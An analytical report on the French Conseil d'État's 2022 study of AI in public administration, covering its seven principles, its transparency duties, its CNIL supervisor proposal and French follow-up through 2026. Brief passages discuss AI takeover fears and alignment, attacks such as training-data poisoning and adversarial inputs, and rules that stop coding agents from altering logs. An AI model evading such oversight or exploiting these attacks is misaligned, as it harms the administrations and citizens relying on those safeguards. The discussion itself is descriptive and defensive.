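# France's Conseil d'État and its 2022 study on artificial intelligence in public action

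## The Conseil d'État as judge, adviser and author of the 2022 study

The Conseil d'État, founded in 1799, is France's highest administrative court. It makes the final ruling in disputes between the public and the state, local authorities or other public bodies, and it also advises the government on draft laws. At the Prime Minister's request, it wrote the study *Intelligence artificielle et action publique* (2022). In it, the Conseil urges French public bodies to use much more artificial intelligence, under seven principles, and proposes the country's data protection authority as AI supervisor. How much weight the study carries depends on the role in which the Conseil wrote it.

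### Rulings, opinions and studies

As a court, the Conseil d'État issues binding rulings. When it annuls a decree, the decree ceases to exist and the administration has to act accordingly. In a leaflet, the Conseil describes itself as the final judge of the executive, local authorities, independent authorities and other bodies that hold public powers.

As an adviser, the Conseil d'État gives its opinion on the government's drafts and proposes the changes it thinks necessary, under the *Code de justice administrative* (2018), which governs the administrative courts. According to the Conseil's display panels for visitors, the government must submit every bill and every ordinance (a measure it adopts, with Parliament's permission, in an area normally left to Parliament) before ministers discuss it, and also submits some draft decrees. The government may disregard the opinion or keep it private.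 A representative of the Conseil told a committee of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of Parliament, that only a small number of opinions become public. Since 2015 the custom has been to publish those on government bills.

In its third role, the Conseil produces three or four studies a year, either on its own initiative or for the government. They can cover any administrative or policy question, and their recommendations are not binding.

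A hypothetical case shows the difference. Suppose the family benefits agency wants software that scores claimants for risk of fraud and selects files for inspection. The Conseil first publishes a study recommending that agencies explain such software to the public. The agency can ignore the study, and no claimant will win a case merely by citing it. The government then drafts a decree to authorise the software and asks the Conseil for an opinion. The Conseil's advisers warn that the agency would keep personal data too long and suggest a shorter period, but the government issues the decree with its original period. Finally, an association asks the Conseil, as a court, to annul the decree. The judges agree that the period is unlawful and annul the decree, so the agency has to stop using the software.

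### The objection to the dual role

The association in that example might well distrust the judges hearing its case, because the institution that advised on the decree is now deciding whether it is lawful. A judge may hesitate to find that colleagues missed a legal flaw.

The European Court of Human Rights has examined this worry in two cases relevant to France. In *Procola v. Luxembourg* (1995), it found that Luxembourg's own Conseil d'État had breached the right to an impartial tribunal because four of the five judges who heard a dairy association's case had earlier advised on the regulation it was challenging. In *Sacilor-Lormines v. France* (2006), brought by a mining company, the court accepted the French Conseil d'État's combination of roles because its earlier opinions had not dealt with the same question as the dispute. It still found a breach because, while the case was under way,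 the government had appointed one of the judges to a senior post in the ministry opposing the company.

The French response likewise separates the people and files involved in advising from those involved in judging. The administrative code, as reproduced by Legifrance (2014), divides the Conseil into one litigation section, which judges, and several administrative sections, which advise. According to AP-HP's *Décret n° 2008-225 du 6 mars 2008* (2008), a note by the lawyers of the Paris public hospitals, a decree of March 2008 set rules on incompatibility for challenges to acts on which the Conseil has advised. Under the code, members who took part in deliberating on an opinion may not help to judge a challenge to the resulting act. A later addition bars the judges from reading the opinion if the government has not published it. The legal chapter *Première partie : les acteurs de la procédure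 administrative juridictionnelle* (2017) approves of this ban and calls the earlier practice of letting judges consult such opinions debatable.

These rules are a good answer to the *Procola* problem, in which the same individuals handled the same text twice, but they do less to address the broader complaint about institutional loyalty. The Conseil's vice-president, who heads it, still chairs both its highest advisory body and its highest judging body, though without a casting vote in the judging body since 2008, as *Section II* (2020), a chapter on the ordinary administrative courts, explains. The advisory and judicial roles also influence each other. After the judges ruled on the intelligence services' use of data in April 2021, the government amended a bill in response, then submitted the amendment to the Conseil's own advisers.

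The bar does not cover studies, because a study is not an opinion on a text that someone can later challenge. This is defensible, since a general recommendation does not decide any case. But it allows members to set out a policy on public algorithms and then judge a case about a particular algorithm a year later.

### The law around the study

The Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertés (CNIL) is France's independent data protection authority, which Parliament created in 1978. It advises public bodies and companies, investigates complaints and can impose fines. Those it penalises can appeal to the Conseil d'État.

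The CNIL enforces the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the European Union since May 2018. The regulation requires anyone who processes personal data to have a lawful ground and a stated purpose. It also restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person.

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, regulates AI systems according to their risk, whether or not they use personal data. It prohibits a few practices and allows high-risk systems only under strict requirements. When the Conseil wrote its study, the Act was a draft less than a year old and still under negotiation. The draft already listed systems for university admission, social benefits and border control as high-risk.

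### From the 2014 study to the 2022 one

The Conseil had earlier discussed algorithms in its 2014 annual study, *Le numérique et les droits fondamentaux*, which examined digital technology from the standpoint of fundamental rights. French law already restricted decisions based solely on automated processing. To make that restriction effective, the Conseil wanted any human who intervened to have a real say in the decision, not just sign what the machine proposed. It also proposed that anyone relying on an algorithm to decide about a person should disclose the data used and the general reasoning, and let the person respond. It wanted the CNIL to have more staff to check algorithms by their results, above all for unlawful discrimination.

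The Conseil d'État repeated all of this in 2022. It insisted on real human supervision, pointing out that people tend to endorse whatever a machine suggests, and asked for explanations, audits and checks for bias. But this time it deliberately put the opportunities before the risks, and remarked that lawyers who write on the subject usually do the reverse.

Jean Castex, then Prime Minister, requested the study on 24 June 2021 (the date is from *Conseil d'Etat releases report on the deployment of AI systems*, an article on AI-Regulation.com). In his mission letter, he called AI a "massive" phenomenon that the public sector could not stay out of. He asked the Conseil to clarify the concepts, map the tools already in use and assess what AI could do for health, justice, education, employment, internal security and the services that investigate tax, customs and competition matters. He also asked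 under what conditions the state should use AI and whether new legal safeguards were necessary. The risks he listed included a loss of state sovereignty, misuse of personal data and too cursory a look at individual situations.

Thierry Tuot, deputy president of the section that advises on interior affairs, chaired the working group. Alexandre Lallet and Thalia Breton, who both sat in the litigation section, were its rapporteurs, the members who do most of the drafting. Three other members of the Conseil took part, one of them also from the litigation section. Three of the four outside members had jobs promoting digital change in government. They were the heads of the state's digital and public transformation directorates and the national coordinator for AI. The fourth was a professor of public law.

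The hearings drew on a wider group, with more than a hundred entries on the list of those heard, including the CNIL's president, the national cybersecurity agency, AI researchers, hospital managers, civil service unions, Google, several consulting firms, the campaign group AlgorithmWatch and members of the European Parliament.

The group also sent a questionnaire to public bodies, and nearly fifty replied. More than 80% of them planned to use an AI system soon, and more than 90% thought that AI could noticeably improve their performance. The Conseil warned against generalising from these figures, since participation was voluntary and bodies already interested in AI were most likely to answer. The list of respondents supports this warning, as it includes ministries, regulators, regions and large cities, but no small town. The answers about obstacles are more informative, because they come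 from organisations that were trying to use AI. Almost all complained of missing or poor data, three quarters lacked support and training, and more than half named the unproven usefulness of projects as an obstacle. Respondents firmly rejected systems that decide without human help.

Castex had asked for the study by the end of 2021. The Conseil's general assembly adopted it on 31 March 2022 and published it on 30 August, after Castex had left office. The Conseil d'État's accompanying press release, *S'engager dans l'intelligence artificielle pour un meilleur service public* (2022), called for a "resolutely" ambitious strategy.

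### A broad definition and a narrower inventory

Castex's letter had described AI as "self-learning" computer programs. The Conseil advised against that expression as misleading and chose a wider definition. It covers machine learning, in which a computer derives a model from examples, and also symbolic AI, in which people write the rules and the machine applies them with some latitude to find a satisfactory or optimal solution. Symbolic AI includes expert systems, which apply specialists' knowledge in the form of rules.

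The Conseil illustrated the difference between rule-based programming and machine learning with a task from its own work, checking whether an appeal is admissible. Programmers can translate the procedural code, including the time limit, into instructions. Or they can train a model on a very large number of past judgments, and it will learn from them that the limit is usually two months and does not start if the contested decision did not include information on how to appeal.

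Because the definition is not limited to machine learning, it covers Parcoursup, the national platform for university admissions, which affects most school leavers. Parcoursup matches applicants with places by a fixed procedure and does not learn from data. But the Conseil wanted to exclude calculators, spreadsheets, word processors and its own case-law search engine, which only finds documents containing a given word. It admitted that the line between simple and complex rule-based software was uncertain, and it did not rule out that people applying the definition would draw it partly according to the risks.

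A complete inventory was impossible because, as the Conseil observed, the Commission's wide definition would have required it to list more or less every information system in the public sector. The Conseil instead compiled a set of illustrations from hearings, documents and the questionnaire, concentrating on machine learning and statistical systems. The Conseil also had no existing list to start from. Ministries' data plans rarely gave an overall view of their AI systems, and the central services in charge of the national AI strategy mostly knew about projects that they had supported, that had come up in discussions with other bodies or that the project leaders had made public.

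The study's first finding was that no field of public action is closed to AI, or should be in principle. Its examples range from waste collection and tax inspection to medical imaging and the removal of names from court judgments. The fire service in the Doubs, in eastern France, had used a tool called PredictOps since February 2021, trained on its records of some 40,000 call-outs a year. The tool uses 1,200 variables, such as the weather, road traffic and river levels, to forecast demand one to 72 hours ahead, so that commanders can call in extra crews.

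Deployment, however, was slow, uneven and often experimental. Inspection and anti-fraud services had gone furthest, services to the public lagged, and uses in staff management were rare. France was not unusual in this, and the Conseil cited a European Commission study of 230 uses in public administration, of which only three involved "radical" change. Few systems made fully automated decisions. Most helped an official to decide or took over a side task such as translation.

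The finding that automated decisions were rare applies to the newer, learning systems, not to all the software French administrations use. The Conseil also reported that rule-based software was widely used to calculate social benefits automatically, in whole or in part. Such software can fall within the broad definition of AI, but the detailed inventory mostly omits it.

The Conseil also expected AI to bring faster processing, round-the-clock service, more equal treatment and better detection of people who do not claim what they are entitled to. These gains were mostly still expectations, and the European study it relied on had found little evidence of significant social or economic effects so far.

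### Written before ChatGPT

The Conseil declined to forecast what AI would be able to do, because what seems impossible tends to become commonplace soon afterwards. It set aside, for example, the question of whether an AI system could write a sound study of AI in the public sector this century. It knew of programs that generated text, and mentioned OpenAI's Codex, which turned plain-language instructions into computer code.

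The 2022 study described general AI, a system capable of most things that humans can do, as science fiction for the time being, and called fears that machines would enslave people or seize power largely exaggerated. The same list of fears included mass surveillance and the manipulation of behaviour. The study argued that people who predict a takeover jump to an all-powerful machine without explaining the steps in between, confuse being able to do something with wanting to do it, and forget that humans can take precautions. In AI-Regulation.com's translation, it says "the risk is not that the machine will take over" but that people give up control by shirking their responsibilities.

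The demand for intermediate steps is fair. The Conseil was less convincing when it dismissed "alignment", the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, as a reductive notion borrowed from fantasy role-playing games. Whether a trained system will pursue the intended goal is a technical question that does not depend on assuming a machine has a will to power.

ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, three months after the study was published. The study had not foreseen it. The Cour des comptes (2025), the national audit body, noted that the second phase of the national AI strategy, announced in November 2021, had not anticipated generative AI either. To show how limited machines were, the Conseil had cited a DeepMind system that failed a secondary-school mathematics test and added seven ones to get six. As of late 2026, AI systems prove new theorems, and a single general-purpose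 model can also translate, write long programs and carry out multi-step office tasks. The Conseil took "narrow" systems, built for one or a few tasks, as the normal case, but they are now only one kind of AI system that a French administration can buy.

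## The study's seven principles and recommendations for public AI

The Conseil d'État saw public distrust as a serious obstacle to wider use of AI in French administrations, so it proposed seven principles to define what it called trustworthy public AI. They apply to any AI system that a public body designs or uses. Most of them also apply to generative systems, which the study did not foresee, because they concern purposes and effects more than particular techniques. The Conseil d'État also warned that the principles can conflict, so administrations have to weigh them against each other.

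### The seven principles

Human primacy requires a public AI system to serve the general interest and to intrude on fundamental rights no more than its expected benefits justify. People must supervise the system, and the administration must be able to carry on without it and answer for its mistakes. The Conseil d'État did not think that more human involvement always means more protection, because machines are more reliable than people at some tasks, such as spotting certain diseases on scans. In 2014 it had called for officials to have a real say, and it now explained how to tell whether they do. If officials approve nearly 100% of a system's recommendations, that is a warning sign but not proof that they lack a real say, since people will rightly follow a very good system most of the time. The Conseil would treat a decision as automated whenever the official who signs it lacks the time or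 skill to judge the case, or considers nothing except the recommendation.

Human primacy also protects the people affected by a system, so anyone stuck in a faulty online procedure should be able to reach a human being. The Conseil suggested that the law could guarantee this help to people who really need it, wherever the online procedure is compulsory.

Performance means that a system does its job well enough and, at a minimum, that the service does not get worse. This matters more in the public sector because dissatisfied users cannot turn to a competitor. The administration chooses the indicators and sets a minimum level, which should be higher when errors are serious or when humans check little. The Conseil d'État illustrated two indicators with the pseudonymisation of court judgments, in which software masks names and other identifying details before publication:

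- precision = correctly masked words ÷ all masked words
- recall = correctly masked words ÷ all words that needed masking

Its sample figures were 98% for precision and 80% for recall. In a judgment with 100 identifying words, such software would mask 80, along with one or two harmless words by mistake. It would miss the other 20, so some people could still be identified despite the high precision.

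The principle of fairness and non-discrimination requires designers to decide what kind of fairness they want and to record the choice. Suppose 60 men and 40 women apply for 20 jobs. Equal numbers would mean hiring 10 of each, while an equal chance of success would mean hiring 12 men and 8 women. Each result is arguably fair, but no system can deliver both. Designers must also look for unintended discrimination. A model trained on past decisions may penalise certain addresses, and thereby people of immigrant origin, even if the data do not include origin. The principle also covers access for disabled people.

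Transparency consists of several separate duties, which the next part sets out.

The principle of safety refers to cybersecurity, meaning protection against deliberate attacks. Breakdowns and accidents fall under the principle of performance. Attackers can exploit weaknesses specific to AI systems by corrupting the training data, making changes to an image that no human would notice but that cause the system to misread it, or recovering confidential training data from a finished model.

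Under the principle of environmental sustainability, AI systems should be environmentally neutral overall, for example across a ministry or a territory, with those that save resources balancing those that consume them. Each project needs at least a brief environmental assessment, and the administration should consider whether a simpler model would do. The Conseil acknowledged that reliable, shared measures of AI's footprint did not yet exist, so nobody could have verified neutrality at the time.

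Strategic autonomy means France can choose whom it depends on and end that dependence. The Conseil dismissed digital self-sufficiency as an illusion. It wanted the state to rely on foreign suppliers only as far as it trusts them, to cooperate closely within Europe, and to keep servers in France or at least in Europe.

### Four duties of transparency

People often use "transparency" for all four of the duties below, but each one gives something different to different people.

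| Duty | Who benefits | What the administration provides |
|---|---|---|
| Access to documentation | Anyone who asks | Existing documents about the system, including its source code, unless a legal exception applies |
| Notice (*loyauté*) | People the system affects | The fact that AI significantly influenced a decision or activity concerning them |
| Explainability | People the system affects | The main reasons for a result, in plain language |
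| Auditability | Authorities that check the system | Records of its aims, design choices, data and processes |

The Conseil d'État thought it unacceptable for the tax office to be unable to explain why an AI system selected a taxpayer for inspection, even though the selection is not itself a decision that the taxpayer can challenge in court. Only an explanation would identify the details in the taxpayer's file that led to the selection. A notice that the tax office uses AI would not identify them, and the Conseil called the source code a paper guarantee for most people because they cannot read it. An auditor could test whether the system selects some groups too often, but the taxpayer might never see the results.

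French law already imposed some of these duties. An administration that bases an individual decision on an algorithm must say so and, on request, explain how it applied the algorithm to that person. Administrations with at least 50 staff must also publish the rules of the main algorithms they use for such decisions. The law sets no penalty for failing to publish them, and the Conseil doubted that this requirement had much effect in practice.

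### Performance against explainability

Simple models, such as decision trees, are usually easy to explain. A neural network with billions of parameters may make fewer errors, but even its designers may be unable to say how it reached a result. The Conseil d'État cited the AI researcher Yann Le Cun, who told a conference in 2017 that clients always preferred an unexplainable model with 99% accuracy to an explainable one with 90% accuracy.

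Those clients, however, were buying a model and were not the people who would be refused a benefit because of it. The Conseil did not require perfect explainability, and remarked that citizens also have to accept not fully knowing how a human brain works. It advised administrations to require more explanation for more sensitive systems and to weigh better performance against what remains unexplained. It saw the aim as satisfying the person concerned more than meeting an objective standard.

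The comparison with the brain is weak, because the law obliges officials to give reasons for many decisions, whatever happens in their heads. Satisfaction is also a risky test, because explanations of complex models generally come from a second, simplified model and can be clear and satisfying but wrong. The study also described another method, which identifies what would have to change in a person's situation to produce a different result. This is easier to check, because officials can rerun the case with that change and see whether the result differs.

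### The main recommendations

The Conseil d'État preferred guidelines to a framework law on public AI, because a law might be too rigid and soon become outdated. The guidelines would define common terms, explain the existing rules and say when administrations may use sensitive techniques such as automated decisions. They would also prepare administrations for the AI Act. Parliament, staff, users and companies would help write them.

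The arrival of ChatGPT a few months later supports the Conseil's worry about outdated law. But the Conseil's doubts about the duty to publish algorithms suggest that administrations may neglect even a legal duty if it carries no penalty, which is a reason not to rely on guidelines alone. Guidelines suit vocabulary and working methods, but people who want to contest a decision need enforceable rights.

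The Conseil also asked the state to invest as much in AI that serves people as in AI that checks on them. Because anti-fraud systems were further along than other uses, it feared that citizens would come to see all public AI as surveillance. The same policy can include both uses. For instance, software that searches benefit files for fraud can also find people who have not claimed what they are due.

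On staffing, the Conseil gave priority to training senior officials, since projects depend heavily on their support and those who know little about AI tend to ignore or distrust it. It also wanted more data experts inside the administration. Even a body that buys its software needs people who can manage the supplier, and buying is not necessarily cheaper in the long run. The state attracted beginners but struggled to keep experienced experts, partly because of pay and poor career prospects. The Conseil proposed more flexible limits on staff numbers and budgets for these posts, whereas existing grant programmes encouraged administrations to outsource.

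Learning systems also need a lot of good data. Unless a specific rule says otherwise, a French administration has no more right to another administration's data than a citizen does. The Conseil wanted the government to consider relaxing this restriction, and thought that administrations often exaggerated the limits set by the GDPR. Easier sharing could spare people from sending the same document twice, but it would also let an office learn more about them than its task requires. Sharing is therefore easiest to justify when its purpose is narrow and the people concerned know about it.

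The Conseil considered computing power important for both performance and sovereignty, and warned that without enough of it France could fall too far behind to catch up. It added that many officials still lacked basic computer equipment.

The Conseil found that too many small teams shared responsibility for public AI. It suggested strengthening the national AI coordinator and Etalab, the data department of the state's digital directorate, DINUM. The state could then offer services and even staff to local authorities, though the Conseil wanted to avoid excessive centralisation.

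### Security uses and their safeguards

The Conseil wrote that security and control uses of AI deserve encouragement, despite the controversy around them, as long as they come with very solid safeguards. In *rapport Conseil d'Etat sur l'intelligence artificielle*, a thread on the forum of Technopolice, a French campaign against surveillance technology, the user raphhart quoted this sentence as a sign of the study's enthusiasm. Another user described an almost mystical belief in safeguards, and a third asked what such checks had achieved against video surveillance in the street. These forum posts by campaigners are not an organisation's official position.

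The Conseil d'État advised against introducing law-enforcement systems before the public and staff accept them, and its call for equal investment would limit their share of spending. But it opposed the complete ban on real-time facial recognition in public places that the EU's data protection bodies wanted. It favoured very strict rules that would still allow the police to look for an abducted child or a known terrorist in a crowd. It was wary of AI-specific bans in general, and preferred that administrations judge case by case, subject to court review, whether an intrusion is proportionate.

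The critics are right that this relies heavily on the safeguards. Judges usually examine a system only after someone learns of it and brings a case, and by then it may have been running for months. The forum users also pointed out that the Conseil itself would often be the court judging proportionality. A ban would avoid this problem, but it would also rule out the search for the child.

### From guidelines to compulsory tools

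In June 2026, DINUM (2026) produced a guide to generative AI for state employees, intended as a common reference on legal duties, ethical principles and good practice. It resembles the guidelines the Conseil had recommended, but it covers only generative AI and is meant only for state employees.

The government also began to supply the tools, extending several of them to all state employees from 16 June 2026, according to Imperatrice's *ChatGPT interdit aux fonctionnaires* (2026). To protect sensitive data, it required a French model and prohibited systems such as ChatGPT. The state planned to invest €655 million in AI for the civil service, according to L'Informaticien's *L'État va investir 655 M€ dans l'IA pour la fonction publique*. In September, ministers signed an agreement with software and cybersecurity industry groups to speed up the use of sovereign tools (numerique.gouv.fr, *Pacte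 Numérique et IA*).

DINUM's *Doctrine IA n°2* (2026), dated 3 December, sets 20 rules for software development, 17 of them compulsory. AI agents may write and review code, but a human must approve each change and remains responsible for it. Agents must not be able to alter the logs, and security must never depend solely on the instructions they receive. Administrations must avoid relying too heavily on one model or supplier. These rules apply the principles of human primacy, cybersecurity and strategic autonomy through specific requirements that a manager can check.

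The largest change to central steering came with a decree of 26 November 2026, which will turn DINUM into the *Autorité de référence de l'intelligence artificielle et du numérique de l'État* (ARIANE) on 1 January 2027. ARIANE will be a directorate under the Prime Minister, responsible for the technical strategy and consistency of the state's unclassified information systems. Despite its name, it will not regulate AI in the wider economy. Its aims include more reliable shared services and less waste, according to Telecompaper's *French govt establishes new authority for AI and digital systems*.

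ARIANE's main new power is to make its shared tools compulsory for state services, according to *Ariane succède à la DINUM* (2026), an article by the IT consultancy SFEIR. ARIANE's director will draw up the list of tools, which did not yet exist as of late November. A ministry that wants to use something else must apply for a temporary exemption, which the director grants if the shared tool does not meet the ministry's requirements for security, confidentiality or availability.

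The new authority addresses the Conseil's complaint about scattered responsibilities, and shared tools should reduce duplication. But the compulsory power applies only to the state's own services, whereas the Conseil had also wanted help for local authorities. Better results are not a ground for exemption, so a ministry whose own translation software makes fewer mistakes than ARIANE's would apparently have to switch unless it could cite a problem of security, confidentiality or availability. That is hard to reconcile with the Conseil's principle that a new system should not make a service worse.

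### The seven principles in the administrative courts

The Conseil d'État also manages the administrative courts, so it has had to apply its principles to its own staff. It did so in December 2025 with the *Charte d'utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle au sein de la juridiction administrative*, which applies to judges and all other court staff. The charter draws on the 2022 study and on the Council of Europe's ethical principles for AI in justice, but its seven principles differ slightly from the study's. It splits human primacy into two principles, one reserving decisions to humans and one requiring systematic human checks, and moves performance from the main list to the part on in-house systems.

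The charter is stricter than the study on human primacy. The study accepts automated decisions under certain conditions, but the charter forbids staff to use AI to interpret the law, establish facts, apply a rule to a case or propose a solution. The charter also notes that people find it hard to abandon a first suggestion, and that they can resist one more easily if they have already thought about the question themselves.

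Performance matters most in the publication of judgments. The courts publish their decisions online as open data, and the charter treats removing names beforehand as a narrow procedural task with limited risk. That is reasonable because the software doesn't affect who wins, but a missed name can still reveal someone's illness or asylum claim. Recall, the share of names the software catches, is therefore the most important measure, and a human check is more important for a sensitive judgment than for a routine planning dispute. Under the charter, staff who use a chatbot for legal research must check that the rulings it cites exist, that it describes them accurately, and that it hasn't missed the most important one.

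Fairness requires attention to the training data. The charter warns that AI systems can reproduce racist or sexist material from the internet, and that a system trained mainly on English-language legal sources may introduce common-law ideas that do not fit French law.

The Conseil published the charter so that anyone can see its rules, including those on transparency. Litigants can learn from it what staff may do with AI, but not whether anyone used AI in their own case. Under the study's duty of notice, the courts would have to tell them only if AI had significantly influenced the decision. An AI-generated list of past rulings that a judge then checks might not count as significant influence, even if it shaped the judge's view of the case.

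The charter's strictest practical rule concerns both cybersecurity and confidentiality. Staff must not put any confidential document into an outside system, including case files, parties' written arguments and draft judgments. The charter compares giving information to a public chatbot with publishing it on the internet. The Conseil d'État nevertheless chose to trust its staff rather than block these chatbots on work computers, so the rule depends on each person remembering it under time pressure.

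For environmental reasons, the charter recommends using an ordinary search engine when one is enough, citing an estimate that a chatbot query uses ten times as much electricity. It also notes that foreign companies host most public chatbots, and requires strategic autonomy for the systems that the courts develop themselves. At the time, these projects covered only low-risk tasks, such as anonymisation and help with legal research.

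In its opinion on a draft of the charter, *Avis n° 2025-5 du 29 octobre 2025* (2025), the courts' ethics body, the Collège de déontologie de la juridiction administrative, anticipated the time when AI becomes part of the litigation process itself.

Rising caseloads have made that more likely. In September 2026 the Conseil d'État released six million euros to develop AI tools to deal with them, according to franceinfo's *Face à l'explosion des contentieux administratifs, le Conseil d'Etat débloque six millions*. Dalloz Actualité called the caseload a tsunami in *Contre le tsunami contentieux, le Conseil d'État se lance dans l'IA*. AI is also part of the cause, according to *Flot, croissant, de contentieux administratifs* (2026) on the law firm blog Landot Avocats. This is presumably because chatbots make it easier to write an appeal.

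How much time the new tools save will depend on what the courts allow them to do. Tools that remove names and find past rulings fit within the charter, but judges spend much of their day studying files and reasoning about the law. A tool that helped with that work would come close to the AI Act's definition of a high-risk system, which covers helping judicial authorities to research and interpret facts and law and to apply the law to a case. The charter excludes high-risk systems, so the Conseil would have to change the charter before using one.

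## The proposal to make the CNIL France's AI supervisor, and what followed

The Conseil d'État also had to consider who would check that administrations and companies obey the AI Act. The 2021 draft required each country to choose a national supervisory authority to apply the regulation, coordinate the other bodies involved, act as the European Commission's single contact and represent the country on a European AI board. The Conseil proposed the CNIL, provided that the government first transformed it.

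The lead authority would normally also be the market surveillance authority, which checks AI systems and penalises breaches, and the notifying authority, which approves and monitors the organisations that certify high-risk systems. A country could split these jobs between several bodies if it gave good reasons. AI inside products that already had their own safety rules, such as medical devices, would stay with the authorities for those products.

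### Why the Conseil chose the CNIL

The draft left governments a wide choice. Even a ministry department could have taken the role, as long as it worked objectively and impartially. The Conseil thought a new, specialised authority perfectly feasible, but it would add an institution to an already complicated system, and giving it its own support services would cost more. It would still have to rely on the existing product-safety authorities.

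The main argument for the CNIL was the overlap with data protection. Many AI systems process personal data, so their operators would otherwise have to deal with the CNIL under the GDPR and a second regulator under the draft AI Act. The two regulators might interpret the rules differently, especially as it was unclear how the GDPR and the draft fitted together. For example, if a hospital bought software that ranks emergency patients, the AI regulator might want it to collect data on patients' ethnic origin to test the software for bias, while the CNIL might object to collecting such sensitive data. A single authority would have to settle the matter internally and give the hospital one answer.

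Two regulators could also punish the same conduct twice. The Conseil accepted that penalties under both laws would be lawful because the laws have partly different aims, but it wanted to avoid duplicate enforcement as far as possible. A single authority might still find two breaches, but it could investigate them together and keep the total penalty reasonable.

The draft AI Act also offered a European precedent, since it made the European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, the supervisor of those institutions' AI systems. The Conseil added that it would be practical for largely the same people to sit on the European boards for data protection and for AI.

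The Conseil saw the CNIL as the head of a network of regulators, not as their replacement. The network could include the regulators for telecoms, energy, transport, finance, gambling and broadcasting, because judging an AI system often takes as much knowledge of the sector as of the technology. These regulators could help approve certifiers or propose penalties for the CNIL to decide on, so the CNIL would not need to build the same expertise itself.

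### The conditions

The Conseil called for massive and immediate investment in the CNIL, which in its view had become one of the most important data protection authorities in Europe while remaining one of the smallest, even relative to the country's size. Britain had doubled the staff of its authority when the GDPR arrived, although it knew it was leaving the EU. The CNIL had gained only 25 posts in 2022, and its salaries made it hard to recruit experienced people.

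The CNIL's board would also have to include AI specialists and more people from the world of innovation. The Conseil expected the board to debate the conflict between innovation and individual rights and reach balanced decisions. It wanted the CNIL to stop being, or seeming to be, only a protector of individuals against a threat, and suggested that a new name could mark the change.

Finally, the Conseil wanted the CNIL to spend a large share of its new resources on helping organisations comply, rather than spending most of them on authorisations, inspections and penalties. Many administrations had told the Conseil that they needed a well-informed contact early in a project, and that the CNIL sometimes stepped in too late or too rigidly, which delayed or ended projects. The Conseil warned that this transformation would be difficult and would need political support at the highest level.

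### Objections to a single lead authority

One worry is that a regulator told to promote innovation will be less strict with innovators. If a single board settles conflicts between innovation and privacy, outsiders may see only the compromise and not what the defenders of privacy gave up, whereas a disagreement between two authorities would be public.

The CNIL, however, already combines advice with enforcement. Its president, Marie-Laure Denis, told a parliamentary committee of inquiry in April 2026 that the CNIL was not only a policeman, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 27* (2026). It answers about 1,500 requests a year from companies and runs "sandboxes", programmes in which it supports innovative projects. In 2025 it also carried out 323 inspections and imposed 84 sanctions. The president refers cases involving the more serious sanctions to a separate committee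 and takes no part in its decisions. This separation makes the dual mission more plausible, though it does not settle how a board with more innovators would write the guidelines.

Workload may be the bigger problem. Denis said that the CNIL received 20,000 complaints a year, up from 7,000 before the GDPR, and that complaints in the first three months of 2026 were up 75% on a year earlier. The CNIL had between a third and a quarter of the staff of its British and German counterparts, for roughly the same responsibilities. With that workload and staffing, it cannot easily move people from complaints to advice, so the Conseil's third condition depends on its first. Denis still had to ask for more resources, although she counted at least ten or so parliamentary reports in favour of supporting the CNIL's resources.

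Another objection is that the CNIL has the wrong expertise. The AI Act borrows heavily from product-safety law, and experience in data protection does not help much in judging whether an AI system will stop a lift safely. The Conseil had largely answered this objection by leaving lifts, toys and medical devices to the authorities that already supervised them. Its proposal was weaker for AI that manages infrastructure such as power or water supply, where the danger is physical and the CNIL has no particular experience.

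Product regulators have the opposite weakness. A European Parliament study, which the law firm DWF (2025) summarised, found that the AI Act extends product-safety methods to fundamental rights, which the usual conformity checks can hardly measure. For example, an inspector cannot test whether software treats benefit claimants fairly in the way they would test a lift's brakes. The CNIL's experience is more relevant to most of the public AI systems that the Conseil was writing about.

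The argument from personal data doesn't cover every AI system, as the Conseil itself pointed out a few pages later. A system can decide crucial questions without processing any personal data. For instance, software that divides a budget between school districts may need only district totals, yet it can treat thousands of children unfairly. The GDPR barely applies to such a system, so there is no overlap to avoid.

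The European Data Protection Supervisor oversees a limited group of public institutions, whereas the French authority would also oversee banks, employers and manufacturers. The European precedent therefore supports having the CNIL supervise public AI systems more than it supports having it supervise the whole market.

Experience with the GDPR gives qualified support for having one authority. Renaissance Numérique (2025), a think tank on digital policy, links the relatively effective application of the GDPR in France to a single national authority with long experience. But an AI supervisor constantly has to balance data protection against other interests, such as competition or copyright, and the think tank notes that applying the GDPR did not require this until the EU's digital laws of 2022 to 2024.

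The CNIL has signed an agreement with Arcom, the audiovisual regulator, and the DGCCRF, the economy ministry's directorate for competition, consumer affairs and fraud control. They use it to apply the GDPR and the EU's rules for online platforms consistently, for example against website designs that trick people into consenting. This suggests that separate regulators can manage the risk of applying rules differently, though doing so takes time.

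### What the final AI Act requires

The final text, on which the Council of the EU (2024) and the European Parliament agreed, no longer provides for a single national supervisory authority. Under Article 70, each country must have at least one market surveillance authority and at least one notifying authority, and must choose one of its market surveillance authorities as the single point of contact. France could still have given the CNIL nearly all the work, but it no longer had to justify dividing it among several authorities.

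Article 74(8) limits that freedom for high-risk systems used in law enforcement, migration and border control, justice and democratic processes, as well as biometric systems used in these areas. For these, a country must choose either its data protection authority or another body that meets the same conditions of independence. This practically rules out a ministry department. The DGCCRF, for example, takes orders from the economy minister, so it could not supervise facial recognition software that the police use.

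The article also protects the courts. Market surveillance must not affect the independence of judges or interfere with their judicial work.

### The scheme of September 2025

On 9 September 2025 the economy ministry published its plan for dividing AI supervision among regulators, which needs Parliament's approval. As the article *EU AI Act Implementation* on AI-Regulation.com explains, the plan would create no new authority, and most companies would deal with regulators they already know. But there would be 17 market surveillance authorities. The CNIL would supervise 15 categories of AI use, the DGCCRF 14 and Arcom 7, with many categories shared. The others would supervise one to three each.

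The chart by DGCCRF et DGE (2025), the two ministry directorates in charge of coordination, includes these allocations:

| AI use | Authority |
|---|---|
| Policing and border control | CNIL |
| Recruitment and staff management | CNIL |
| Education | CNIL |
| Vocational training | DGCCRF |
| Access to public benefits and other essential services | CNIL, or the banking and insurance supervisor for financial institutions |
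| Social scoring, which the Act prohibits | DGCCRF and CNIL |
| Chatbots and deepfakes (duty to inform people) | DGCCRF and Arcom |
| Medical devices | The medicines agency and DGCCRF |
| Critical infrastructure | Security officials in the ministries concerned |
| Systems that judicial authorities use | Conseil d'État, Cour de cassation and Cour des comptes |

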